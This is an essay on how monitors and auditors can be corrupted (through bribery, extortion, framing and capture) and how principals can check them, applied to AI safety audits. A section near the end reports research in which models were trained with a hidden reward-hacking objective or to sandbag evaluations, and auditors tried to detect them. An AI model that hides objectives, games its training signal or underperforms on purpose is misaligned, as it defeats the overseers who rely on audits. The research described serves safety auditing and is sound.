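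Both sides then have to trust the equipment. One way to check it is for the supplier to deliver extra devices and the other side to take apart a random sample. If the supplier has tampered with one device in ten, taking 22 apart gives a 90% chance of finding at least one altered device. But a spy may need only one. If one of 100 devices contains a hidden transmitter, the host would have to take 90 apart for the same chance of finding it.

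Governments can also limit who inspects and what they see. A state can refuse an individual IAEA inspector, and can ask for "managed access", which lets it protect commercial secrets and other sensitive information. At uranium enrichment plants, inspectors can enter the most sensitive area at short notice, but only for agreed activities such as taking samples and measuring radiation.

The same limits can help an operator cheat. Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) recounts the allegation that one defendant worked with the Southeast Asian company to control access during audits and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. An operator that asks inspectors to stay out of a server hall may be protecting a trade secret or hiding an empty room. The IAEA's rules require that managed access still let inspectors reach a credible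 conclusion. For a data centre, that could mean letting the operator cover its screens and withhold its code, but not choose which servers the inspectors test.

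## How can a monitor abuse its position, and what does that do to deterrence?

If the allegations in the Supermicro case are true, the auditor who went to the paid entertainment skipped the work and accepted something close to a bribe. The table separates these two abuses from four others, using only hypothetical examples.

| Abuse | What the monitor does | Hypothetical AI example |
|---|---|---|
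| Shirking | Skips the checking | An auditor approves a developer's cyberattack tests after reading only the company's summary |
| Bribery | Accepts a benefit for not reporting a real violation | A developer promises an auditor a consulting contract if the report leaves out an undeclared training run |
| Extortion | Demands payment for not reporting an innocent party | An inspector threatens to report missing chips at a data centre where none are missing |
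| Framing | Reports an innocent party | An evaluator who earns a bonus for each finding fabricates a dangerous answer from a safe model |
| Capture | Serves the monitored party's interests, with or without payment | Officials who hope for jobs at a developer keep accepting its excuses for missing tests |
| Leaking or trading on secrets | Exploits confidential information | An auditor learns that a release will be late and sells the developer's shares before the announcement |

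### What corruption does to the threshold

Suppose a monitor catches a violator who faces a fine of *f*. Any bribe smaller than the fine leaves both better off, so Polinsky and Shavell assume in their 2001 model that the monitor and violator always agree on one. The bribe is λ*f*, where λ (lambda) is the monitor's bargaining power, between zero and one. In their example, λ is 0.7 and the fine is $10,000, so the violator pays the monitor $7,000.

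The same monitor can threaten to report someone who has done nothing wrong. An innocent person facing a $10,000 fine will also pay $7,000 to avoid it. The monitor gets the chance to do this with probability θ*p*, where *p* is the chance of catching a real violator and θ (theta) is 0.3 in the example.

Someone who violates the rule gains *g* but expects to pay *p*λ*f* in bribes. Someone who complies expects to pay θ*p*λ*f* in extortion. Violating is therefore worthwhile when

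*g* > *p*λ*f* − θ*p*λ*f* = (1 − θ)*p*λ*f*.

Corrupt monitors lower the threshold from the *pf* that applies with honest monitors, or $1,100 at a detection probability of 0.11, to 0.7 × 0.11 × 0.7 × $10,000 = $539. The share of people who violate rises from 45% to 73%, and welfare falls from −$98 to −$289 per potential violator.

Bribery lowers the threshold by $330, because a violator who gets caught pays $7,000 instead of $10,000. Extortion lowers it by another $231, because an innocent person now expects to pay that much (0.033 × $7,000), as with mistaken fines. Breaking the rule therefore costs only $539 more than obeying it. If monitors could threaten the innocent as often as they caught the guilty, the threshold would be zero.

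A captured monitor can weaken deterrence more than a bribed one, because the violator doesn't have to pay for the monitor's silence. If three in ten monitors kept silent for free and the rest were honest, the threshold would be $770, the same as if every monitor took $7,000 bribes but none extorted money.

Leaks don't change the threshold if auditors are as likely to leak a compliant company's secrets as a violator's, because both companies expect the same loss. But the risk of leaks gives every company a reason to keep auditors out, as the dispute over inspectors who spied in Iraq illustrates.

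Some bribes fail because neither side can trust the other. A health inspector who has taken a restaurant owner's money could still threaten to report the violation and demand more, and an owner who expects this won't pay. The inspector can solve the problem by giving the owner the evidence. This might be harder for an AI auditor, because a developer could never be sure that the auditor hadn't kept a copy of a digital file.

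### Rewards for reporting violators

A principal can try to outbid the offender by paying the monitor a reward, *r*, for each violation it reports. Suppose also that a second enforcer discovers bribes with probability *q*_B, cancels them, and fines the offender *f*_OB and the monitor *f*_EB. The model assumes that this second enforcer is honest.

A violator will pay a bribe of *b* if that costs less on average than the fine:

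(1 − *q*_B)*b* + *q*_B *f*_OB < *f*.

The monitor will accept if the bribe is worth more on average than the reward:

(1 − *q*_B)*b* − *q*_B *f*_EB > *r*.

A bribe can satisfy both conditions only if *q*_B(*f*_OB + *f*_EB) is less than *f* − *r*. In other words, the penalties they expect for bribery must be smaller than what they save between them by hiding the violation. Bribery therefore stops once the reward reaches

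*r*_B = *f* − *q*_B(*f*_OB + *f*_EB).

The same reward also makes it more tempting to report innocent people. Suppose someone discovers framing with probability *q*_F, takes back the reward and fines the monitor *f*_EF. A false report pays when (1 − *q*_F)*r* is greater than *q*_F *f*_EF, which means that the reward is above

*r*_F = *q*_F *f*_EF / (1 − *q*_F).

In Polinsky and Shavell's example, all the fines are $10,000, and the state detects 10% of bribes and 6% of framings. The reward that ends bribery is $10,000 − 0.10 × $20,000 = $8,000. The highest reward that doesn't encourage framing is 0.06 × $10,000 / 0.94 = $638. At $638 monitors still take bribes, while at $8,000 a monitor expects to make $6,920 from each false report. Any reward between these amounts leaves monitors with a reason both to take bribes and to frame people.

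The next table compares the two rewards with the earlier cases. The last two rows use a detection probability of 0.12 and include the cost of looking for corrupt monitors.

| Situation | Threshold | Share who violate | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest monitors | $1,100 | 45% | −$98 |
| Bribery but no extortion | $770 | 62% | −$192 |
| Bribery and extortion | $539 | 73% | −$289 |
| Reward of $638: only bribery remains | $935 | 53% | −$175 |
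| Reward of $8,000: only extortion remains | $888 | 56% | −$189 |

The low reward is better here, but a high reward can be better with different numbers. Polinsky and Shavell also consider a case where monitors can frame innocent people only a tenth as often as they catch violators, and λ is 0.3, so an unchecked bribe would be $3,000. Bribery then does more damage than extortion, and the best reward is $9,600. Each innocent person whom a monitor threatens pays $9,386, but such threats are rare.

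Gradually raising the reward for reporting violations may only make bribes larger. *Incentive Payments for Civil Servants* (2013) gives the example of an inspector who has caught a factory polluting. If the reward for reporting the factory or the penalty for taking its money rises somewhat, the inspector demands a larger bribe. Bribery ends only when the inspector demands more than the factory will pay. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, raising the reward from $638 to $2,000 raises the bribe from $7,546 to $8,000. As the reward approaches $8,000, the bribe approaches $10,000, and then bribery stops.

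Mookherjee and Png (1995), in *Corruptible Law Enforcers*, find that penalising corruption more severely may cause a factory to pollute more. An inspector who hopes for bribes has a reason to look for pollution, and a heavier penalty makes the search less profitable. Mookherjee and Png still regard bribes as an inefficient way to motivate inspectors and conclude that society should eliminate corruption.

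For a large AI developer, the reward needed to prevent bribery could be impractically large. The hypothetical developer faces a €600 million fine under the EU's AI Act. Suppose it would face another €600 million fine for bribing an auditor, the auditor could pay at most €1 million, and the chance of detection were 10%. The reward would then have to be about €540 million, which no regulator will pay an auditor for one report. A larger fine for bribery would be more practical, since the developer, unlike the auditor, can afford it. If that fine were €6 billion, a 10% chance of detection would deter the bribe without any reward.

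Raising the fine for the original violation can also help, if it isn't already at the maximum. If every violator pays a bribe equal to 70% of a $1 million fine, raising the fine to about $1.43 million restores the original deterrence. If the monitor also extorts innocent companies at the rate in the example, the fine would have to be about $2.04 million, and those companies would then face larger extortion demands.

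Rewards can also distort honest work. A monitor who earns money only for personal catches has little reason to help with a colleague's investigation, and too many monitors may pursue the same easy violations. University of Technology Sydney's *Honesty may be more efficient than incentives in organisations* (2026) argues that heavy use of incentives can signal distrust and weaken honesty in people who would have told the truth anyway, and that fixed salaries may work better in jobs where truthfulness is essential. AI auditing is such a job, but a fixed salary gives a dishonest auditor no reason to refuse a bribe unless the auditor might lose the job.

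### Why the model doesn't punish extortion

Polinsky and Shavell would fine bribery and framing as heavily as possible, but they wouldn't penalise extortion. With a reward of $638, the monitor wouldn't profit from a false report, so nobody takes the threat of one seriously and there is no extortion to penalise.

With a reward of $8,000, the monitor can credibly threaten to frame an innocent person, who pays $8,656 for the monitor's silence. Refusing would cost the person $9,400 on average, because the false report leads to a $10,000 fine and there is only a 6% chance that the state discovers the framing and returns the money.

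If a fine for extortion is too small to stop it, innocent people pay more, because the monitor demands compensation for the risk of being fined. If the fine is large enough to stop extortion, the monitor files the false report instead and collects the reward. In the example, an innocent person then loses $9,400 on average instead of $8,656, and the threshold falls from $888 to $862, so punishing extortion leads to more violations.

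This result depends on two assumptions that Polinsky and Shavell themselves question. One is that a monitor can frame people without effort. If creating an opportunity to frame someone takes work, a penalty for extortion makes that work less worthwhile, and fewer innocent people face a threat. The other is that innocent people know whether the monitor would carry out its threat. Some monitors may be bluffing, and a penalty that stops a bluffer saves the victim money without leading to a false report.

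Both assumptions look doubtful for AI audits. An auditor who invents a failed safety test needs a result that holds up when someone else reruns the test. The developer may also not know whether the auditor would publish it. So penalties for extortion by AI auditors are probably worth having, despite the model's result.

### Higher pay and bonds

A principal can also make the monitor's job too valuable to risk. Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed paying monitors more than they could earn elsewhere, as Olken, in *Corruption Lecture*, explains with a simple formula. A monitor earns a wage of *w* and could earn *v* in another job. One who takes a bribe of *b* gets caught with probability *q* and has to take the other job, but otherwise keeps both the wage and the bribe. Honesty is just as profitable when

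*w* = *qv* + (1 − *q*)(*b* + *w*), which gives *w* − *v* = *b*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

Suppose an auditor could take a $100,000 bribe with a 20% chance of getting caught. To deter this, the wage premium, *w* − *v*, has to be $100,000 × 0.8/0.2 = $400,000. If the chance of getting caught is 50%, a premium of $100,000 is enough.

Such premiums are expensive, so Becker and Stigler suggested selling the job. An auditor who pays $400,000 to take up the post and then earns the $400,000 premium makes no more overall than in another job, but still has $400,000 to lose. The payment works like a bond. In principle, the state could almost stop checking for bribes and demand a larger bond instead. With a 1% chance of detection, the bond would have to be $9.9 million. Few auditors could raise that much, and Olken points out that the state would be tempted to fire honest auditors and sell their jobs again.

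According to Landes and Posner's *The Private Enforcement of Law*, Becker and Stigler also favoured privatising law enforcement. If a private enforcer kept the entire fine, a violator could never offer the enforcer more than it would get by reporting the violation. In Polinsky and Shavell's terms, *r* would equal *f* and bribery would end. But the reward would be far above $638, so the enforcer would profit from framing innocent people.

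The evidence on higher pay is mixed. Ghana doubled its police officers' salaries in 2010, partly to reduce bribe-taking on the roads. Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang compared bribes on truck trips in West Africa before and after the raise, using officials whose pay had not changed as a comparison group. The better-paid police put more effort into collecting bribes and took larger ones. This fits the formula if officers who took bribes had almost no chance of losing their jobs, because a higher wage then adds little to the penalty they expect.

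Olken also describes a study by Di Tella and Schargrodsky of a crackdown on corruption in Buenos Aires hospitals that began in 1996. During the first nine months, when monitoring was most intense, the prices hospitals paid for basic supplies fell by 14.6%. Monitoring then eased, and prices rose to about 10% below their original level. Hospitals that paid their purchasing officers more had significantly lower prices only in this second period. So a wage premium seems to need some monitoring to work, but may matter little when monitoring is very strict, perhaps because even badly paid officers then have to behave.

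A monitor can also value a job for its future bribes. Olken reports that in Niehaus and Sukhtankar's study of an Indian public works programme, officials stole less from one type of project when theft from the other type became more lucrative, apparently because they didn't want to lose access to the better opportunity. An auditor might likewise turn down a small bribe and still be corrupt.

Low pay affects who applies. Besley and McLaren (1993) compare three wages for tax inspectors: one that matches their pay elsewhere, a higher one that deters bribery, and a "capitulation wage" so low that only dishonest people take the job. They work out when each brings in the most tax revenue after administrative costs. Paying the capitulation wage is a form of tolerance, since the government accepts bribery to save on wages. It would suit an AI safety regulator badly, because the regulator's job is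 to prevent harm, and an inspector who sells clean reports doesn't prevent any. Some people accept lower pay out of public spirit, so a low salary alone doesn't show that a regulator's staff are corrupt.

### Which corruption to tolerate

Khalil, Lawarrée and Yun (2008), in *Bribery vs. extortion*, conclude that a principal should never tolerate extortion but may be better off allowing some bribery. A bribe works like a reduced fine because it still costs the violator money, whereas extortion takes money from someone who did the right thing. Their model has no honest outsider to catch corrupt supervisors, so the principal has to rely on how it pays them.

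The result depends on who can forge evidence. In the model, a supervisor acting alone can hide evidence but can't forge it, while a supervisor and a worker together can. Police officers, for example, can't easily fake a clean blood test for a driver by themselves, but they can if the driver supplies another sample.

Suppose an AI auditor can't tell whether a developer followed a safety procedure. The auditor could take a bribe and, with the developer's help, forge records showing that the procedure was followed. To prevent this, the principal could reward the auditor for honestly reporting "inconclusive". But an auditor with real proof that another developer complied could then extort that developer by threatening to hide the proof. The threat is credible because the auditor would collect the same reward for reporting "inconclusive". The principal may therefore do better to offer no reward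 and tolerate some forged records.

Khalil and colleagues find that the principal should stop bribery too if nobody can forge the evidence, even with help. They suggest that technology such as red-light cameras can make evidence harder to manipulate. Tamper-proof logs of safety tests might do the same for AI audits, which would reduce the amount of bribery worth tolerating.

When the worker has little bargaining power, the supervisor can demand a larger bribe, which punishes bad behaviour more. The principal can then offer the supervisor a smaller reward for refusing bribes, which reduces the temptation to extort. A rich AI developer dealing with a small auditor probably has more bargaining power. It might buy the auditor's silence with a small bribe, which would do little to deter misconduct.

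*Corruption and Development* (Bardhan, 1997) describes a more general defence of bribery, that it may improve efficiency where regulations are pervasive and cumbersome. This might apply to a developer that pays an official to stop delaying a harmless form, but a developer that pays to skip a test for biological weapons risks seriously harming other people.

Removing all corruption can be worse than tolerating some of it. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, detecting bribery with probability *q* costs $1,000 × *q*² per potential violator, and detecting framing costs the same. A single reward of $4,000 would end both if the state detected 30% of bribes and about 29% of framings. That would cost about $172 and bring welfare to −$270, only $19 better than the −$289 from leaving corruption unchecked. Ending framing and extortion but leaving bribery does better, at −$175. Even unchecked corruption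 is better than no enforcement, which gives −$500.

If catching corrupt monitors cost a tenth as much, ending all corruption would cost about $17 and would be the best policy. Larger fines would have a similar effect. Polinsky and Shavell note that Mookherjee and Png recommend eliminating bribery on the assumption that fines can be as large as necessary. If the violator and the monitor could each pay a $1 million fine for bribery, a 0.5% chance of detection would stop it. No reward would be needed, so there would be no added temptation to frame anyone. For AI, the case for tolerating bribery is strongest when the penalties for it are small and checking auditors is expensive, and a legislature can partly change both conditions.

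Tolerated corruption may not stay at the level the principal chose. Olken gives a model in which the chance of catching a corrupt official falls as more officials become corrupt, perhaps because fewer honest colleagues remain to report them. If 40% are corrupt, the chance is 60%. If the bribe and the wage premium are both $100,000, corrupt officials then have reason to stop, because a premium of $67,000 would be enough to keep them honest. When corruption rises to 60%, the chance of being caught falls to 40% and the premium needed rises to $150,000, so honest officials have reason to become corrupt. The tipping point is 50%, and a temporary crackdown that brought corruption below it could have a permanent effect. In a field with only ten audit firms, a sixth firm becoming corrupt would be enough to give the remaining honest firms reason to follow.

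## Who monitors the monitor, and where does the chain end?

Most remedies for corrupt monitors assume that somebody honest will catch them. A principal may not have anyone like that, and may not even know whether the monitor did any work. Ann, the restaurant owner, dealt with this by secretly taking money from the till on some nights and paying Bob only for a correct report. He couldn't tell which report would be correct unless he counted the money.

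### Robinson and Friday

Rahman works out the payments for a worker called Friday and a monitor called Robinson. Working costs Friday 1 in effort, and watching costs Robinson 1. The owner secretly tells Friday to work with probability μ (mu) and to shirk the rest of the time. Robinson earns 1/μ for reporting work when Friday was told to work, and 1/(1 − μ) for reporting shirking when Friday was told to shirk. Any other report earns him nothing.

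If μ is 0.9, a correct report of work pays 1.11 and a correct report of shirking pays 10.

| What Robinson does | Average pay | Effort saved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches and reports the truth | 0.9 × 1.11 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Rests and reports "worked" | 0.9 × 1.11 = 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Rests and reports "shirked" | 0.1 × 10 = 1 | 1 | 2 |

Robinson gains nothing by resting. If the owner raises both payments by 10%, watching is worth 2.2 and resting only 2.1.

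Robinson doesn't need to watch every day. If the owner sends him with probability σ (sigma), Friday earns 1/σ on days when Robinson watches and reports that Friday worked. If σ is 0.2, Friday earns 5 on one working day in five, on average, which just covers his effort.

The owner can't get Friday to work every day, though. If Friday always worked, Robinson could report correctly without looking, so he would stop looking, and Friday would then shirk. The inspection game has the same problem. Planted shirking solves it by giving the monitor something to find even when everyone obeys the owner.

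The owner can get as close to perfect compliance as it likes, but only by offering very large rewards. If Friday is told to shirk on 1% of days, Robinson's reward for noticing has to be 100, and at 0.1% it has to be 1,000. Robinson's average pay stays at 2 because he earns the larger rewards less often, but the owner must be able to pay them when they fall due. If an AI audit takes $50,000 of effort and the largest bonus a regulator can credibly promise is $1 million, at least 5% of audits need a planted flaw.

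A planted flaw doesn't have to do damage. Rahman suggests that the owner could tell Friday to change the colour of his socks instead of telling him to shirk. An AI developer could put a wrong figure into its test records and correct it before anyone relied on it.

The example also assumes that Robinson sees the truth whenever he looks. If he noticed only half of the planted shirking, the payments would have to double, to 20 and 2.22, and his average pay would rise from 2 to 3. So poor auditing tools also make it more expensive to motivate the auditor. Requiring the auditor to say what the flaw is helps, because a lazy auditor is then unlikely to earn the reward by guessing.

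### If the worker and the monitor talk

The contract fails if Friday reveals his instructions to Robinson, because both can then rest while Robinson still gives the answer that earns him payment.

Rahman accepts this weakness but offers some defences. Robinson has no particular reason to believe Friday, and the owner can give Friday a reason to mislead him. Under a second payment scheme, Friday earns money when the owner told him to shirk and Robinson wrongly reports that he worked. This makes Friday's tips unreliable, but Robinson could still pay him to tell the truth. With a second worker, the owner can design payments that resist such bribes too.

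Testing AI auditors with planted flaws is difficult because a regulator can't easily put a flaw into a company's model or records without help from somebody at the company, and that person could warn the auditor. The company might want the auditor to be warned, since a perfect score on the test makes the auditor's clean reports on the company more convincing. The regulator could limit the risk by telling only one or two employees, or by sending the auditor a model that the regulator had prepared itself.

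### Planted tests in practice

Many organisations already use contracts like Bob's. Rahman's examples include the US Transportation Security Administration, which superimposes images of bombs on airport screeners' displays and sends people through checkpoints with hidden weapons. Investigators from the US Government Accountability Office have smuggled nuclear materials across the border and obtained Medicare billing numbers without proper documents. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks such as judging the quality of images, includes some images whose quality is already known.

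ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators got mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. That shows the screening failed, but not whether the screeners were inattentive or their equipment couldn't detect the items. If the equipment was at fault, a principal that fires the screeners will get the same result from their replacements.

Police forces have used planted tests to look for dishonesty. In New York, internal investigators dropped wallets containing marked money near randomly chosen patrol officers to see whether the officers would turn them in with nothing missing. They also set up fake gambling operations to see whether officers would offer protection for a fee. A few honest officers joined corrupt groups as informants, and even that small number meant other officers couldn't be certain whom to trust.

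### Planting flaws in AI models

The nearest AI equivalent is an exercise described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to exploit errors in the software that scores models' answers during training, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. Four teams that didn't know about this objective then investigated the model, and three found it. The fourth team, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not.

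Later exercises have produced weaker results. Anthropic gave the same model to an automated auditor. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that the auditor found the hidden objective in 13% of attempts, or 42% when another program combined the findings of many investigations. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained models to underperform on purpose, and a second team couldn't reliably tell them from ordinary models.

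These exercises suggest that an auditor who can only query a model may miss things that one with deeper access would find, although four teams and one model are a small sample. They test skill and provide very little evidence about honesty, because the teams knew they were taking part in an exercise, nobody offered them money to ignore a problem, and they had no client to lose. An auditor that performs well in such an exercise might still leave a finding out of a report on its largest customer.

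A test of an auditor's honesty works only if the auditor believes the job is real, and it probably needs to include a temptation. For example, somebody posing as a manager could ask the auditor to drop a finding and hint at a larger contract next year. Entrapping people this way could damage trust between regulators and auditors, and in a field with a handful of audit firms, auditors would soon learn to recognise the tests.

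A perfect score on a small test doesn't show that an auditor rarely misses flaws. An auditor that catches ten planted flaws out of ten could still miss 26% of flaws in general, since an auditor with that miss rate would catch all ten about one time in 20. To show with the same confidence that its miss rate is below 5%, it would have to catch 59 out of 59, and few AI auditors do that many audits in a year.

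### The infinite regress

Whoever runs the planted tests could sell warnings to the auditors, so someone has to check that person too. In his economics Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, Hurwicz (2007) notes that this seems to require infinitely many guardians. But he thinks everyday experience is less discouraging, since many rules are enforced fairly well.

One of his answers is to close the chain into a circle. Guard 1 watches the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. This works if being watched makes people behave. Three AI audit firms could review one another's work this way, but each would know that a harsh review might provoke one in return, and the three could agree to be lenient.

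Hurwicz also points to people whose ethics rule out corruption and who have enough power or respect to restrain others. He calls them intervenors and thinks they exist, though they may be rare. A principal that finds one can end the chain there, but it is hard to recognise such a person beforehand.

Ambition can also give people a reason to check the monitors. Hurwicz describes an agency whose members took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, who passed a share to their own supervisors. Higher judicial officials then set up a sting operation that led to arrests. They probably acted for selfish reasons, as the operation advanced their careers and protected them from blame.

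In a democracy, the chain can end with voters, because they can remove officials who tolerate corruption. However, Mishra (2004) observes in *Corruption*, a review of the economics of the subject, that citizens have little control over politicians' incentives beyond deciding whether to re-elect them. Voters also have to find out what happened, which is easier when a bridge collapses than when the evidence behind an AI safety report is confidential.

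### When every checker is for sale

A chain of checkers can deter some misconduct even if none of them is honest. Basu, Bhattacharya and Mishra point out in *Notes on bribery and the control of corruption* that a monitor bargaining over a bribe has to allow for the possibility of being caught and having to pay a bribe too.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose a company faces a $100,000 fine and offers its auditor a bribe, *B*. There's a 20% chance that a second auditor catches the first and could impose the same fine for taking the bribe. The second auditor is also corrupt, as is the third, and so on without end, so every bribe in the chain is the same size. The company will pay at most $100,000, and the auditor will accept no less than 0.2*B*, the amount it expects to pay the next auditor. If they settle halfway between these amounts, then

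*B* = ½ × (100,000 + 0.2*B*), which gives *B* = $55,556.

If nobody checked the first auditor, the bribe would be $50,000, so the endless chain of corrupt auditors adds 11% to what the company pays when caught. If each auditor had an 80% chance of catching the one below, the bribe would be $83,333, which is much closer to the fine. A chain of corrupt auditors is a poor substitute for an honest auditor, but it is better than a corrupt auditor whom nobody checks.

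The chain also needn't cost much. If each level rechecks a random 10% of the work of the level below, 1,000 audits require 100 rechecks, then 10, then 1. These 111 rechecks add about 11% to the cost of the audits if a recheck costs as much as an audit. An auditor has no incentive to skip an audit if being exposed by a recheck would lose it more than ten times what it saves by skipping. The person at the top does only one recheck, so skipping it does little harm, but a dishonest person in that position can do far more because they may be able to suppress any finding from below.

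### Misbehaviour that nobody has to check

Rahman ends the regress differently. The principal can use planted tests to discourage any departure from the monitor's instructions that changes its reports. If a departure never changes the reports, whatever the worker does, nobody needs to prevent it, because the monitor still catches the worker's misconduct just as well. For example, if an auditor is told to read every page of a company's test logs but instead uses a program that flags exactly the same problems, the principal has no reason to care.

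The auditor might then depart from this new method too. A planted test can reveal the departure if it changes the reports, and otherwise the departure doesn't matter. Since Rahman's monitor has a finite number of options, the sequence eventually reaches a method from which any profitable departure can be detected.

This argument covers only the auditor's reports. An auditor could do a perfect audit and also copy the model's weights, and the reports would be the same. The argument also requires that somebody can at least occasionally tell the worker's misconduct from good behaviour. In one of Rahman's examples, Friday can play solitaire in a way that looks exactly like work to Robinson, so no payment scheme can get Friday to work. If an AI model could underperform on tests without leaving any trace, adding honest auditors wouldn't help.

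Somebody still has to give the secret instructions and make the payments. Alchian and Demsetz would make the monitor the owner, who keeps whatever profit is left. Rahman objects that an owner who pays the workers from that profit gains by claiming that they shirked. In his version with two workers, the payments pass only between Robinson and the workers, so the owner has nothing to gain by lying and doesn't need a monitor. A public agency that ran planted tests could be in a similar position if its budget didn't depend on how many auditors failed. But the agency's staff would have a stake in the result if an auditor were willing to pay them for advance warning.

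### When another checker stops being worth it

A principal can also send several checkers to inspect the same company. If each misses 20% of violations and their misses are independent, two checkers together miss 4% and three miss 0.8%. If all miss the same 20%, the second and third find nothing new. The middle column of the table assumes that half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot they all share and the rest are independent.

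| Number of checkers | Missed if independent | Missed if half the misses are shared | Missed if all are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 10.0% | 20% |

Let *m* be each checker's miss rate, *H* the expected annual harm from violations if nobody checks, and *c* the annual cost of a checker. With independent checkers, the first *n* miss a share *m*ⁿ of violations, and the next one catches 1 − *m* of those. Another checker is worth paying for only if

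*m*ⁿ(1 − *m*)*H* > *c*.

Suppose *H* is $10 million and a checker costs $500,000. The first checker prevents $8 million of harm, the second $1.6 million and the third only $320,000, so the principal should stop at two. If *H* were $100 million, the principal should stop at four.

With the half-shared blind spot and *H* at $10 million, the second checker prevents about $890,000 of harm and the third less than $100,000. If using checkers with different methods halved the blind spot from 10% of violations to 5%, two checkers would miss 7.4% of violations instead of 11.1%. That would prevent about $370,000 more harm, nearly four times as much as adding a third checker with the original blind spot. For AI audits, a principal might therefore do better to have one team query the model and another examine its training data than to have three teams run similar tests.

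Extra checkers may also stop trying. In the earlier inspection game, an inspection cost 1 and a catch was worth 5, so the monitor needed at least a 20% chance of finding a violation for an inspection to be worthwhile. Suppose 20 of 100 companies violate and the first checker misses 4 of them. Fewer than 5% of the 84 companies that passed are then violators, so an inspection by the second checker returns only 0.24 on average, against a cost of 1, and it will rely on the first checker's work instead. The higher a checker is in the chain, the fewer real violations are left to find, and the more it needs planted ones to give it a reason to inspect.

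### Internal and external auditors

A cheaper arrangement is to have an expensive auditor check only some of a cheap auditor's work. Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée modelled this in 1993 with a cheap internal auditor who might collude with the manager and a more expensive external auditor who won't.

Suppose an internal audit costs $100,000 and an external one $1 million. The company and the internal auditor together gain $500,000 by hiding a violation, but lose $5 million if an external auditor exposes them. Sending an external auditor after 10% of clean internal reports is enough to make collusion unprofitable. The total cost is about $200,000 per company, a fifth of the cost of sending the external auditor every time.

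The saving depends on the penalty. If the two could lose only $1 million, half of the clean reports would need an external audit, and the cost would rise to $600,000. If they could lose only $500,000, the external auditor would have to check every company, and the internal auditor would add nothing.

An AI developer's own safety team could serve as the internal auditor. It knows the systems well and the developer already pays it, but it has an obvious reason to please its managers. Finding an external auditor who won't collude is harder. Kofman and Lawarrée assume one exists, so their model shortens the chain of monitors but doesn't show how to end it.

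### Keeping the monitor's price secret

To bribe a monitor, a company also has to know how much to offer. *Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) shows that a principal can make the amount hard to judge by secretly giving monitors different incentives.

Suppose a company gains $100,000 from a violation and loses $200,000 if the monitor reports it. A monitor who hides the violation has a 20% chance of being caught and losing the job. If the job pays $500,000 more than the alternatives, the monitor expects to lose $100,000 by hiding the violation, so the company would have to offer its whole gain as a bribe. (In this model, unlike Becker and Stigler's, a monitor who gets caught keeps the bribe.) A uniform premium of $500,000 is therefore just enough to deter the violation.

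Now suppose the principal secretly pays the premium to only half of the monitors. A company that offers a $100,000 bribe still gives up its whole gain. If it offers only a few dollars, the monitors without a premium will accept, but the other half will report it. Its expected loss is then half of $200,000, which again equals its gain. The violation is still not profitable, but the average premium has fallen to $250,000. The principal can cut the average to about $153,000 by spreading premiums from zero to $500,000, with more monitors at the low end.

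Randomising can also backfire, because monitors already differ in ways that companies can't see, such as how bad they would feel about taking a bribe. Suppose 4% of monitors would accept a bribe that exceeded their expected loss by $20,000, 16% if it exceeded the loss by $40,000, and 36% if by $60,000. A company offers $80,000. If every monitor expects to lose $40,000, 16% accept. If half expect to lose $20,000 and half $60,000, the acceptance rates are 36% and 4%, which average 20%, so in this case the principal should treat all monitors alike.

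A principal rarely knows enough about its monitors to tell which case it is in. It can't find out just by comparing reports before and after a change, because a fall in reports could mean fewer violations or more bribes. Ortner and Chassang suggest comparing monitors who already have different incentives, since companies can't tell them apart and so treat them alike. Suppose monitors with low, middling and high premiums report violations at 2%, 5% and 12% of companies, and the middling premium is halfway between the other two. Replacing some middling premiums with equal numbers of low and high ones costs the same. If companies' behaviour didn't change, the reporting rate among those monitors would rise from 5% to 7%, the average of 2% and 12%. More monitors would be refusing bribes, which would make violations less profitable, so a small change of this kind would be an improvement.

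Auditors may see unequal pay for equal work as unfair, and resentment may make them easier to bribe. Ortner and Chassang suggest instead varying how closely auditors are watched, which matters little to those who report truthfully. New York's Operation Ampscam did something similar when police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who offered them bribes. An AI regulator could secretly recheck some auditors' work more often than others'. But this becomes less effective if auditors can prove to companies how closely the regulator watches them, or if a company can keep changing auditors until it finds one who will take a small bribe.

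### Whistleblowers and muted responses

Employees can sometimes expose both a company and its auditor because they know what happened, but the company can threaten to punish them for speaking up. If the principal investigates only after a complaint, the company can infer from any investigation that someone complained. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing*, therefore argue that the principal should sometimes investigate without a complaint and need not always investigate after one.

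Their numerical example shows why. The company gains 5 from misconduct but then loses 10 if it is investigated. An employee who reports the misconduct gains 4 if an investigation follows, while one who stays silent gains 1 if an investigation happens anyway. The company loses 20 for each unit of harm it inflicts on the employee. It threatens to retaliate after any investigation, just harshly enough to make silence the better choice. If the threat works, the company has to carry it out only when an investigation happens without a complaint.

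| Investigated after a complaint | Investigated without a complaint | Cost to a guilty company of its best response | Net gain from misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 5 |
| 100% | 1% | 0.9 | 4.1 |
| 50% | 5.2% | 5 | 0 |
| 100% | 10.3% | 10 | −5 |

The first policy fails completely, despite sounding the toughest. The company's threat silences the employee, so no investigation happens and the company never has to retaliate. The third policy deters the misconduct, even though the principal ignores half of all complaints. Routine investigations are common enough that the company would often have to carry out its threat, at a cost of 87 each time, so silencing the employee no longer costs less than facing the complaint.

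The fourth policy acts on every complaint and also works, but it investigates twice as many innocent companies as the third. The extra investigations may be justified when the complaint is about a safeguard against biological weapons, because few people would accept ignoring half of such reports. For smaller matters, the third policy works with fewer investigations.

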